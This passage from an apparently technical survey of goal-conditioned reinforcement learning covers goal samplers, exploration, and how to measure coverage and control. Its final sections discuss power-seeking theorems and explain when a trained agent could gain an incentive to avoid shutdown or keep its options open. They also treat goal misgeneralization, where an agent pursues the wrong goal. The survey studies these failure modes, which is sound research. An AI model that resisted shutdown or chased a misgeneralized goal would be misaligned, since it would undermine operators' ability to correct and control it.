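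Visited places therefore become less attractive to the agent than unvisited ones. Once the agent reaches the goal, its experience includes a route whose states actually led there. Training moves those states' vectors towards ψ(g), and the agent repeats the route. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this second phase but did not prove that it must occur. They compare the first phase to R-MAX, a classical algorithm that assumes every state gives the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise.

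The proof relies on the rescaling, but Liu and colleagues say they did not normalise their vectors. Without rescaling, the same calculation leaves the shared part unchanged. The original training objective also penalises large scores, which could shrink the shared part instead, but the proof does not cover that case.

### Tests of the account

The effect does not depend on a neural network. Bastankhah and colleagues also found it when they stored a vector of 16 numbers for each state in a table and told the agent how each action would change the state. They tested this agent on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked discs between pegs. Before the first success, the vectors of the states it visited most came to resemble the goal's vector less than those of other states did. After the first success, they came to resemble it more.

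This exploration depends on representing each state as a short vector. An agent that instead stored a separate number for each pair of state and goal needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. This is probably because learning about visited states doesn't change the numbers stored for a goal the agent has never reached. With vectors, changing one state's vector also changes how similar it is to every other state's vector, including the goal's.

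The most direct evidence that the agent is drawn to places resembling the goal comes from experiments that changed the vectors but not the maze. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues gave one patch of floor the goal's own vector. The agent visited the patch much more often, and often detoured to it even when it went on to reach the true goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room during training and testing. They also forced an agent to keep walking in one direction, and the places along its path gradually lost their resemblance to the goal.

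Another experiment compared a constant command with varied ones. The goal vector matched no place in the building, and two patches started out unlike it. With a constant command, the agent avoided the patches, and the places it visited lost their resemblance to the goal. When the command was a new random vector in each episode, the agent entered the patches, and the resemblance elsewhere did not fall to zero. The agent often became trapped in small areas that still looked slightly more like the goal. Varied commands thus interfered with the pruning, but these commands did not correspond to places the agent could reach, so the result is weak evidence about a sampler such as MEGA.

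The avoidance might also make the agent slow to try the only route to a real goal, if that route passed through a patch that happened to start out unlike the goal.

Impossible goals led to different behaviour in the two papers. In the tabular world, the agent eventually covered the whole building and then wandered at random. Liu and colleagues' agent, which used neural networks, headed towards an impossible goal in a maze, got stuck and left many places unvisited. This may be because a network gives neighbouring places similar vectors, so places beside the goal may keep resembling it however often the agent visits them.

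### Coverage with noise and an irrelevant dimension

If the agent explores by ruling out possible goals, it should waste less effort on novelty unrelated to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by comparing it with an agent trained with PPO and random network distillation, which gives a bonus for states where a network's predictions are still poor, usually unfamiliar ones. This second agent was also rewarded for reaching the goal. Both agents used neural networks and trained for 300,000 steps in a four-room maze of 11 by 11 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners.

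The researchers then added a third coordinate in two ways. In one, it took random values whenever the agent was in a particular room, like a television showing static. In the other, the agent could move freely along the new coordinate, but it was zero at both the start and the goal. The table gives the share of all cells that each agent visited.

| Maze | Cells | Single-goal agent | Novelty agent |
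|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Random values in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Irrelevant dimension | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

In the plain maze, the single-goal agent covered slightly more than the agent rewarded for novelty. In the version with random values, it covered far less, although its success rate was still at least as high. An agent finds new cells in the noisy room just by staying there, so coverage in this version partly measures time spent in that room. The novelty agent spent two to four times as much of each episode there as the single-goal agent did, even after it had found the goal.

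The result for the irrelevant dimension is less clear. The single-goal agent visited 40 per cent of the 1,331 cells, or about 532, but only 121 cells have the extra coordinate at zero. At least three quarters of the cells it visited were therefore irrelevant to the task. It still wasted a great deal of effort, though less than the novelty agent. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference.

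The command never changed in any of the three mazes, so varied commands cannot explain where the single-goal agent went. Its exploration came from training on relabeled goals and from the way the learned vectors changed. Someone who looked only at the goal sampler would have predicted almost none of it. The exploration also differs from what an entropy-maximising sampler is designed to produce. MEGA would set rare values of the random coordinate as goals if the goal space included them, whereas the single-goal agent searches for one place and can leave much of the space unvisited.

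### How far the evidence goes

The original tasks involve a simulated arm with one object, or a point in a maze. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams of agents in simulated StarCraft battles, with the single goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero. In four of five battles, the method was the only one tested that won, and in the fifth it won about three times as often as the best alternative. Saved policies show that the team fled at first, then stood still to shoot, and tried several other tactics before its first win.

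The win rates are weaker evidence about exploration than they appear to be. Every hit brings the total health closer to zero, so the achieved goals reflect partial progress, while the other methods received a reward only for winning. However, Nimonkar and colleagues report that their method is not overly sensitive to how they define the goal.

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic finding but also shows its limits. It tests agents in two ant mazes, with the most distant point in each as the only goal. Ordinary contrastive learning had some success, while three of the four other existing methods, including one with hindsight experience replay, had none. The paper's own method, C-Slerp, did better than all of them. It uses the learned vectors to calculate intermediate targets between the current state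 and the goal, and gives the policy one of these to pursue, so the policy's immediate target changes while the user's goal stays the same.

The benefit of intermediate targets grew with the length of the task. Ordinary contrastive learning did about as well as C-Slerp at building a tower of two cubes, but fell behind when the tower was taller or the agent had to use a gripper. C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes, while agents with curiosity or novelty rewards never succeeded on the eight-cube task in a billion steps. Yan, Cho and colleagues likewise found in *Scaling the Horizon of Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* that contrastive learning struggles as the number of things that can move increases, and that methods that shorten the planning horizon help.

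Deeper networks extend what contrastive agents can do. Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes networks of up to 1,024 layers and simulated humanoids that learned to catapult themselves over a maze wall. But it does not isolate the effect of commanding a single goal.

One failed run is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the pruning account. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes a contrastive agent that stalled in a large ant maze, even though its learned vectors represented areas it never visited as close to the goal. Under the pruning account, those areas should have attracted the agent. The paper presents the run as an illustration from one seed and does not claim to explain the failure. Perhaps the ant could not yet walk to those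 areas and so could not rule them out either.

Uneven exploration also affects how well the agent can reach other goals commanded later. Liu and colleagues found that single-goal agents could still reach easier goals along the route, most clearly in the lid and peg tasks. *ViSA* (2026) points out that contrastive learning uses visited states as its training goals, so its value estimates are accurate only for a limited set of goals. The paper's method generates extra examples of hard-to-visit states, which improved the estimates for such goals in simulation and on real robots. Single-goal agents particularly need this correction because they stop exploring new states once they can reach the commanded goal.

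## Measuring coverage and control separately

An agent that is always given the same goal can still explore widely, so evaluators cannot infer coverage or control from the goal sampler. They have to measure both on the trained policy.

### A test procedure

1. Before training, fix a reference set of goals and starting states. Evidence that the goals are reachable should come from outside the agent, for example from the layout of the building or from another controller. If the set came from the agent's own history, the test would leave out every place it failed to find.
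2. Freeze the policy, switch off exploration noise and command every reference goal equally often.
3. For each attempt, log the start, the commanded goal, the final state and the number of steps spent within tolerance of the goal.
4. Report the support (how many places the agent reached at least once), the entropy of the reached states, the success rate for each goal, and the estimated mutual information between commands and outcomes.

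If the evaluator instead tested each agent on its own training goals, the mutual information would depend on both the quality of the policy and the variety of goals the agent's sampler produces.

Researchers also need to report how they define success. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* counts an episode as a success if the agent enters the goal region at any of 1,000 steps, and separately reports how many steps it spends there. An ant that runs straight through the target gets the same success score as one that stops on it, but spends much less time there. Success also depends on which coordinates define the goal. One of the paper's tasks checks the position of the robot, and another checks the position of a ball that the robot has to move.

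### Two agents in four rooms

Suppose an evaluator tells agents to go to each of four rooms equally often. One agent ignores the command and wanders evenly through the building. Another always obeys when sent to room 1 or 2, but goes to room 1 when sent to room 3, and to room 2 when sent to room 4. The table adds two more policies.

| Policy | Rooms reached | Entropy | Mutual information | Success in rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average success |
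|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders evenly | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 25% |
| Obeys for two rooms | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100, 100, 0, 0% | 50% |
| Always goes to room 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100, 0, 0, 0% | 25% |
| Right room half the time, otherwise another at random | 4 | 2 bits | 0.21 bits | 50, 50, 50, 50% | 50% |

If agents were ranked by entropy alone, the wanderer would place above the agent that obeys. The wanderer can have the same average success as an agent that never leaves room 1, and the two-room agent can have the same average success as one that is unreliable everywhere. If tested only on its own two goals, the two-room agent would score 100 per cent and appear to control the whole building. Mutual information isn't enough either, since an agent that always goes one room too far has the full 2 bits and never succeeds.

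Some evaluations report two of these measures together. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports both return and entropy over goal states. But its policies don't receive a goal as input, so neither number measures how well a policy reaches a goal it is given.

Success rates for individual goals take more space to report, but other measures can't easily replace them. Matthews and colleagues plot a separate learning curve for every goal in their survival game, and the plots show that agents never achieved many of the goals in the game's full version.

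### Errors in measuring coverage

In the grid worlds used to test *SUN*, every method eventually reached full coverage, but their entropy differed substantially because some methods kept returning to small areas. Entropy over all visited states can also fall harmlessly. On a pendulum task, the SUN agent's entropy fell during training because the agent had to swing through the same slow, low positions many times to reach the rare ones. Measuring entropy over only the final states avoids this problem.

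The paper divides entropy by its maximum, which makes poor coverage look better than it is. Fifty bins in each of two dimensions make 2,500 cells, and an agent that visits only 250 of them evenly would score 0.71 out of 1. Reporting 2 to the power of the entropy in bits is clearer, because it gives the equivalent number of evenly visited cells, here 250.

Grids become impractical as dimensions are added. Eight dimensions with 50 bins each would give about 39 trillion cells, so for its eight-dimensional task the paper estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples instead. With camera images, even a good entropy estimate may mostly measure irrelevant differences between images.

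The choice of cells matters in low dimensions as well. On the puck's table, squares 5 centimetres wide hide small movements, and a puck that wobbles across a boundary appears to reach two places. Cells should have a fixed size, chosen before the test. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG*, recommend bins that each hold the same number of samples, because these maximise the entropy of a recorded brain signal. Such bins can help when measuring information, but if an evaluator fitted them to each agent separately, every agent would appear to have perfect coverage.

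Mutual information depends less on the encoding than entropy does, because any one-to-one change of coordinates leaves it unchanged. Merging positions into larger cells can lower its true value but not raise it, so a coarse grid may miss some of the agent's control.

### Errors in measuring control

The simplest estimate of mutual information uses the observed frequencies as the probabilities in the formula. With few samples, this estimate is too high because chance differences between the outcomes of different commands look like effects of the commands. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, using simulated neurons whose responses are unrelated to the stimulus. The error grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the number of samples.

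The same error would be large in a typical goal-reaching test. Suppose a puck is equally likely to land in any of 24 squares, whatever the command, so the true mutual information is zero. If the evaluator commands each square ten times, the estimate will average about 1.5 bits. With 100 attempts per square, it will still average about 0.17 bits.

Magri and colleagues describe a simple check, which is to pair the commands and outcomes at random and recalculate the information. Random pairing destroys any real relationship, so any information that remains is estimation error. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for testing the original value and an average error to subtract from it.

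Continuous goals need other estimators. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. In low dimensions, estimators based on neighbouring samples, which take little compute, were more accurate than those that train a network to tell real pairs from random ones. The network-based estimators worked with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low, but they could not measure high values, so they would fail on the agents with the best control. Estimators built on generative models handled high values better but tended to overestimate when samples were scarce.

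*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can give a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. A thousand test episodes therefore cannot certify the unlimited information that perfect control over a continuous position would carry.

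Success rates provide a way round some of these difficulties. If there are K equally likely goals, no outcome counts as success for two of them, and average success is p, then a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

I(S; G) ≥ log₂ K − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(K − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With 24 goals and 90 per cent success, the mutual information is at least 3.7 bits out of a possible 4.6. This requires no density model, only a reliable judge of success, so it also works for images. It can greatly understate control, though: for the two-room agent it guarantees only 0.21 bits, the value for the unreliable agent in the table.

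### Past visits and lost skills

An agent that once reached all four rooms but now stays in room 1 still has data from all four in its replay buffer. *METRA* (2023), which introduces a skill-discovery method, uses three measures to distinguish current coverage from past coverage. Policy coverage counts the places reached in 48 trajectories from the current policy, each with a randomly chosen skill. Queue coverage uses the latest 100,000 training trajectories, and total coverage uses every trajectory since training began. In a simulated kitchen, most methods reached the maximum total coverage, so the paper compared them on the other two measures.

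Total coverage can never fall, so it cannot show that an agent has lost a skill. Average success may not show it either, because an agent that learns to reach room 3 but forgets room 1 has the same average as before. An evaluator can find such losses by saving the policy at intervals, repeating the reference test on each saved copy and comparing the results goal by goal. The best of several noisy results partly reflects luck, so an apparent loss is worth checking by testing the earlier and later copies again.

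### Latent goal reaching

Skill-discovery agents are harder to test, because their codes do not name an outcome. Researchers often report the agent's own estimate of mutual information instead. Choi and colleagues point out that this score can saturate and does not always correspond to the quality of the behaviour. Their alternative, latent goal reaching, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of target states.
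2. Feed each target to the agent's learned posterior, which returns the code that best matches it.
3. Run the policy with that code for a fixed number of steps.
4. Measure the distance between the final state and the target, and average over targets.

For an ordinary goal-conditioned policy, the code is the goal, so the metric is the average distance to the goal. This puts both types of agent on the same scale.

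For simulated walking robots, the targets came from expert policies trained to move at various speeds and in various directions. There were 294 targets for most robots and 42 for the half cheetah. The researchers compared only velocities. They also reported how often the posterior could identify the commanded code from the states the agent visited.

Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN with and without a form of hindsight relabeling on three robots, testing five different skill counts on each. Relabeling improved the information score in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but the velocity error got worse in 9 of them. For a humanoid with 1,000 skills, relabeling made the skills much easier to tell apart but less useful for reproducing the experts' movements. The posterior's accuracy rose from 10 to 76 per cent, while the velocity error rose from 0.33 to 1.57.

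A poor score can mean that the posterior chose the wrong code or that the policy executed the right one badly, and the score alone does not show which. The score also depends on the targets. If the experts only walk and run, learning to do somersaults would not raise an agent's score.

### Testing every start and goal

On a small grid, an evaluator can test every combination of start and goal. Dash (2026) does this in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, testing each trained policy on all 4,032 combinations in an open 8-by-8 grid. Every goal can be reached within the 16-step time limit. Half the agents in this comparison trained on evenly sampled goals. The others drew 70 per cent of their goals from the edge, so each edge square came up about three times as often as each interior square. Each sampler was run with 20 random seeds.

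| Goal sampling | Mean success over all combinations | Range across seeds | Edge goals | Interior goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 44% | 26–67% | 31% | 40% |
| Edge-biased | 46% | 15–70% | 34% | 37% |

The edge-biased sampler slightly improved success on the goals it favoured and reduced it on the others, but the differences between samplers were much smaller than those between seeds. The last two columns probably come from training episodes, because they match the success rates Dash reports for training, and rates of 31 and 40 per cent cannot average to 44.

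Training success was a poor predictor of how well the final policy performed. Two of the uniformly trained agents each succeeded in 41 per cent of training episodes and in almost half of the last 100, but in the full test one succeeded 47 per cent of the time and the other 26 per cent.

To explain the failures, Dash draws an arrow from each square to the square where the policy would move next for a given goal. Following the arrows from any start leads to the goal, to another square where the agent gets stuck, or into a loop. With one policy, the agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every start but missed the diagonally adjacent goal at (4, 3) from most starts, because it entered a loop elsewhere.

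This suggests a test that needs little computation. Dash defines local goal support as the share of squares next to the goal from which the policy steps into it. If the share is zero, no start other than the goal itself can succeed. For the uniformly trained agents, a share of one half or less identified goals with success below 25 per cent, with 92 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall. A high share is less conclusive, because distant starts can still end in a loop. Across all five settings in the study, including a larger grid and one with walls, the policy led from at least half of the squares to the same wrong destination in 54 per cent of the maps.

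These agents trained for only 500 episodes, or about eight per goal under uniform sampling, so longer training might reduce the variation. The exact analysis also needs a deterministic world with a finite number of states. For a puck, an evaluator could approximate the local test by starting the puck just outside the tolerance around each goal.

### From symptoms to causes

The logs are not enough to prove why an agent failed, but some combinations of measurements suggest where to look first. Some of the checks below also require the training logs, including the sampler's commands and the relabeled goals.

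| Symptom in the logs | Likely cause | Component to check |
|---|---|---|
| High success on the agent's own goals, low success on reference goals, and little variety in commands | Goals copy past experience and collapse towards the start | Sampler |
| Commands keep naming rare places that the agent almost never reaches again | Rarity counts for too much and reachability for too little, as with blocks that fell off the table | Sampler |
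| One goal takes up more and more practice while its success stays near one half | The sampler seeks intermediate difficulty, but chance decides the outcome | Sampler |
| High mutual information but low success | The reward makes outcomes distinguishable without tying them to the named goals | Reward |
| The agent stands still or avoids the object | A distance penalty makes clumsy attempts cost more than doing nothing | Reward |
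| High success but little time near the goal | Passing through the goal region earns full credit | Reward |
| Predicted success far exceeds measured success, mainly where outcomes are random | Hindsight bias, with too few goals chosen independently of the outcome | Relabeling |
| Nearly every relabeled transition is a success, but the object never moves | All the hindsight goals are the object's starting position | Relabeling, and the source of first contact |
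| Wide coverage but almost no mutual information | The policy ignores its goal input, or random events move the agent | Reward and relabeling |
| Total coverage holds steady while success on old goals falls | Updates no longer include enough of the goals the agent had mastered | Sampler and relabeling |

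## What the trained policy inherits from the sampler

A training procedure can maximise coverage without producing a policy that seeks coverage. In MEGA, the entropy objective acts only when SELECT picks a goal. Once the episode starts, the policy receives the sparse reward for reaching that goal and nothing for visiting rare places. If the goal is the centre of the table, the policy receives −1 for every extra step it takes to push the puck through an unexplored corner on the way. In Skew-Fit, similarly, the sampler raises the goal entropy H(G) and the policy lowers the conditional entropy H(G | S). Deleting either method's sampler after training would not change how the policy works.

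This separation depends on the usual setup, in which each episode has one goal and the return covers only that goal. Even then, the sampler determines what the policy is trained on, which affects the final policy.

### What carries over without a new incentive

The sampler's most direct effect on the trained policy is uneven skill. An arm that has practised mostly at the edge of the table may place the puck less accurately in the middle. If its misses tend to end near the edge, an observer could mistake poor aim for a preference for the edge.

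The policy also uses one network for every goal, so behaviour that suits the common goals can spread to the others. Suppose the goals have collapsed towards the starting state, as they can under RIG, and 99 out of 100 goals require the puck to stay where it is. An arm that never touches the puck then succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If training stops within one percentage point of the best possible score, the result may be this policy, which fails at every goal that requires a push.

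Exploratory behaviour carries over from training only if it is part of the policy. MEGA's extra random actions come from the program that collects the data, so they end with training. Soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, instead rewards the policy itself for varied actions, so some randomness remains in what it learns. But a policy can get this reward by varying its actions while staying in one place. In single-goal contrastive agents, exploration comes from the learned vectors that guide the policy.

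The sampler may also affect how the policy handles unfamiliar goals. MEGA's agent reached a wider variety of places in the ant maze than the agent that chose goals of intermediate difficulty. Pitis and colleagues suggest that its policy would therefore cope better if the desired goals changed, but they did not test this. Wider practice can also teach unwanted skills, as when MEGA set goals off the table. An arm that has practised these goals may be better at knocking blocks to the floor, but it still has no incentive to do so when told to stack them.

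### When returns run on into the next goal

The policy's incentive changes if its return includes rewards for later goals. The following calculation is our own, not a published result.

Suppose an agent can satisfy its current goal in either of two places: B, which is one step away, or A, which is two steps away. As soon as it succeeds, the sampler commands a second goal. From A, every possible second goal is one step away. B lies behind a one-way door, so from there a share p of the second goals is out of reach and the rest are one step away. Each success earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The two routes are worth

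A: 0.9² + 0.9³ = 1.539

B: 0.9 + 0.9²(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.81(1 − p).

The best policy takes the longer route to A once p exceeds about 0.21. But if the episode ends at the first success, A is worth 0.81 and B is worth 0.9, so the best policy always takes B.

The sampler determines p. Suppose there are 24 possible second goals, and going to B puts four of them out of reach:

| How the sampler picks the second goal | p | Value of A | Value of B | Best route |
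|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near the start, with 2% on the four goals | 0.02 | 1.539 | 1.694 | B |
| Uniformly over all 24 | 0.17 | 1.539 | 1.575 | B |
| Half the time from the four, because they are rare | 0.50 | 1.539 | 1.305 | A |

Every row uses the same building and reward function. The rows differ only in how often the sampler selects the goals that B would make unreachable.

The threshold for p is (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.04 when γ is 0.98. The detour is never worthwhile when γ is below about 0.62. A longer series of goals strengthens the incentive. If a new goal arrives at every step and the door never reopens, the threshold at γ = 0.9 falls from 0.21 to 0.11.

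The agent can also have an incentive to give up most of the later goals, if the sampler is more likely to choose one of the few that remain. Suppose the agent can satisfy its first goal in one step on either side of the door, with 20 of the later goals on one side and four on the other. If more than half of the commands are for one of the four, the best policy goes through the door and gives up the other 20.

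A sampler that checks reachability, like SUN's, can remove the incentive altogether. If the sampler waits until the agent has arrived and then commands only goals the agent can still reach, p is zero and B is always better. The agent loses nothing by closing the door, because the sampler will then never command a goal behind it. An agent might even gain by entering a place where only easy goals are reachable.

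In off-policy training, the relevant p comes from the distribution the algorithm uses for next goals when it updates the value function, which may differ from the distribution of goals the agent pursued. A policy that has learned to take A would also keep doing so after training, even for an operator who gives it only one goal, because nothing in its input indicates whether a goal is the last.

### Training without resets

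Returns might seem most likely to continue in reset-free training, where nobody puts the robot and its objects back after each attempt. The agent pursues one goal after another and must start each attempt where the last one ended.

But the standard update values the next state for the same goal, so it still covers only one goal at a time. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study agents that switch between attempting a task and returning to the start. When the agent switches, the algorithm can treat the last state as the end and give it no future value, or it can add the value of continuing towards the old goal, as their method RISC does. Neither rule includes the value of the next goal in the return, so the policy would have no reason to take A.

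Patil and colleagues show that cutting off future value when the agent switches policies lets the training loop influence the policy by accident. The cutoff changes value estimates most in states where switches happen often, and where they happen depends on both the task policy and the policy that returns the agent to the start. Each policy's values then depend partly on the other's behaviour. RISC's rule keeps the targets consistent.

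*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) likewise keeps the test objective separate for each goal, even though training runs continuously. In its experiments, a standard algorithm performed substantially worse when it went 200,000 steps between resets instead of 200. *Leave no Trace* (2017) shows how this can happen with an agent that had to swing a ball into a cup. Without resets, once the agent had caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. An agent that also learned to undo its success did learn the catch.

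The benchmark in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the reward collected during training can be a poor guide to what the final policy can do. In one task, a gripper had to bring a mug to any of four positions. A standard algorithm collected an average reward of 0.012 per step during training, and its final policy scored 0.32 out of 1. A method called R3L, which alternates between attempting the task and running a second controller that seeks novel states, collected only 0.001 per step, but its final policy scored 0.96. R3L's novelty-seeking during training did not prevent its final policy from learning the task.

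The benchmark paper also reports that when reset-free training succeeds, it tends to find more robust policies. This is evidence of inherited skill, since an agent that has practised from many starting points can recover from more of them. But reset-free training failed at inserting a peg, where no reset-free method scored above 0.02, while an agent with frequent resets scored 1.

*Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy to reach goals in the fewest estimated steps and a separate network to explore, which is rewarded where the agent's model of the world is uncertain. When goals were chosen for exploration, a simulated ant roamed the whole arena, although the test concerned only one corner. Yang and colleagues reduced this excess exploration by sometimes setting starting positions and test goals as the agent's goals, and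 by training the goal-reaching policy on them more often. The new method did better than the original on the three hardest of eight tasks. It did not require changing either policy's reward, which suggests that the excess exploration came largely from the choice of goals.

Some environments contain states from which the agent cannot return, such as those in which an object has fallen off the table. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, add an explicit penalty for these. Their agent learns to predict which states are irreversible, using labels from a person, and gives any action that leads to one a value of

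(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ),

where R_min is the lowest ordinary reward and ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. With R_min at 0, ε at 1 and γ at 0.9, the value is −10. If B in the calculation above were irreversible in this sense, the agent would take A for any p, even if the episode ended at the first success. On object-manipulation tasks, the method needed only about 100 human interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. Here the policy does have an incentive to keep some options open, but the designer put it there and the sampler did not.

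### Policies with a direct reward for spread

An agent can also receive its reward for spreading out. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* trains a collection of policies, called a mixture, and picks one at random for each episode. If d(s) is the discounted share of time that the mixture spends in goal state s, the objective is

Σ [ d(s) − d(s)²/2 ],

summed over the goal states. A mixture that spends all its time in one goal state scores 0.5, while one that divides its time evenly among four scores 0.875.

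The algorithm uses recent episodes to estimate d(s), the share of time the current mixture of policies spends in state s. It then trains a new policy with a reward of 1 − d(s) in each goal state and zero elsewhere, and adds that policy to the mixture. If the mixture spends 80 per cent of its time at the left goal and 20 per cent at the right, the next policy receives a reward of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so training favours going right without any command to do so. In four simulated robot tasks, the method matched the highest return among competing methods while visiting a diverse set of goals.

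After training, a user cannot ask this agent for the left goal, and running the mixture of policies still spreads visits across goals. With Skew-Fit or MEGA, the spread stops once the user, rather than the sampler, chooses the goals. Each policy in the mixture might still head for a single goal, with the variety coming from the random choice among policies.

State marginal matching, which the paper uses for comparison, rewards a mixture of policies for matching a target distribution of states. In a small test environment with three goal states, the mixture also spent time in non-goal states because the target gave them some weight. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the entropy objective instead guides the choice of behaviours to sample. The label "maximum entropy" therefore doesn't show whether a trained policy has an incentive to spread,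 since the entropy term may enter the policy's reward or only affect the choice of what to practise.

### Power-seeking theorems and commanded goals

Many people worry that capable agents will try to keep their options open whatever their goals are, for example by resisting shutdown. Training on a wide range of goals might seem to encourage this.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of the claim for environments with finitely many states and certain symmetries. They define a state's power by averaging the best achievable return over a distribution of reward functions:

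POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V* is the return of the best policy for each reward function R. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of ½, because the agent must accept whatever reward it finds there. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one neighbour and stay there, has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

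The distribution of reward functions plays the same role as a goal sampler, since each goal amounts to a reward for being in one place. The choice of distribution matters just as much. Turner and colleagues note that the dead end has the most power if the only possible reward is for being there.

Their main results concern most reward functions. If the rewards of any function are swapped among the states in every possible way, then in at least half of the resulting functions that favour one option over the other, the best policy chooses the option that leads to more possibilities. Suppose a corridor leads left to one room and right to three. An ideal goal-conditioned policy turns right for three of the four possible commands and left when it is sent to the left-hand room. It turns right for more commands only because more of the rooms are on the right. Under any particular command, the number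 of rooms on each side doesn't affect which way it turns. If a sampler named the left-hand room nine times in ten, the policy would usually turn left.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to decision procedures that need not be optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them. One example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and returns A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It returns B for five of the six numbers even though it has no goal. A goal-conditioned policy is designed to be redirected by commands, so if most commands lead it to the same kind of outcome, that isn't evidence of a drive toward that outcome.

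The calculation with two routes shows that the average over goals enters the policy's own return when a randomly chosen goal follows each success. The value of finishing in a place then includes the average value of the goals available from there. This average is close to Turner and colleagues' measure of power, with the sampler supplying the distribution. In ordinary episodes, the policy has an incentive only to keep its current goal within reach. That can include avoiding shutdown on the way to the goal, but the incentive exists even if the sampler always chooses the same goal.

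Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what a trained agent would do in situations not covered in training. Many reward functions can be consistent with the agent's behaviour in training but differ on unvisited states. They assume that the agent has learned one of these functions at random and then must choose in a new state between shutting down and continuing. If n reachable states can each be revisited often enough to make up for the delay, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n = 9.

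The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those n states. Because training visited none of them, the swap does not change how well the reward function explains the agent's behaviour. A sampler could affect this result by changing which states remain unvisited. Wider coverage would leave fewer of them, and the theorem would no longer apply if the agent could return from the new state to states visited in training. The proof also requires nonnegative rewards and a high discount factor. For a goal-conditioned policy, the proof's most doubtful assumption is that the agent has a randomly selected internal goal, since the command is supposed to supply the goal.

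Other work questions how much the theorems predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so knowing that an agent tends to seek power does not help predict its choice. The paper argues that this knowledge is probably more useful where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that showing an agent would avoid shutdown does not show that it would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner and colleagues offer the latter claim only as a conjecture.

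### Choosing training situations by regret

There is better experimental evidence that the choice of training situations can leave a policy with the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the mouse competently goes to the corner in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

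Their first theorem generalizes the earlier arithmetic about the idle arm. Suppose returns are scaled between 0 and 1, the two goals can be distinguished in a fraction α of the training mazes, and training stops within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet this stopping criterion.

The proposed remedy is to choose mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's actual return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the procedure selects more of those mazes. By the second theorem, a policy trained to within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is within ε of optimal for any mixture of the available mazes.

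Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds, using PPO throughout. In two of the worlds, a mouse trained on mazes sampled from a fixed distribution learned the intended goal only if about 10 per cent of the mazes distinguished the goals. In the third, it needed 1 per cent. In the corner world, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. The most flexible method creates variations on high-regret mazes. When given the exact best possible return, it worked in all three worlds at every positive fraction tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

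When the method did not know the best possible return, it had to estimate it from the highest return seen so far. In a world with keys and chests, this version did worse than a fixed distribution, because good returns in the informative mazes were too rare for a reliable estimate. The methods also could not select informative mazes that never appeared, unless they could create those mazes through edits.

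Regret would help with the goal behind the randomly opening flap, which GoalGAN keeps assigning for practice. If no policy can succeed more than half the time, an agent that already succeeds half the time has zero regret. But its estimated regret would stay at 0.5, because the estimate subtracts the average result, 0.5, from the best result seen, a success worth 1.

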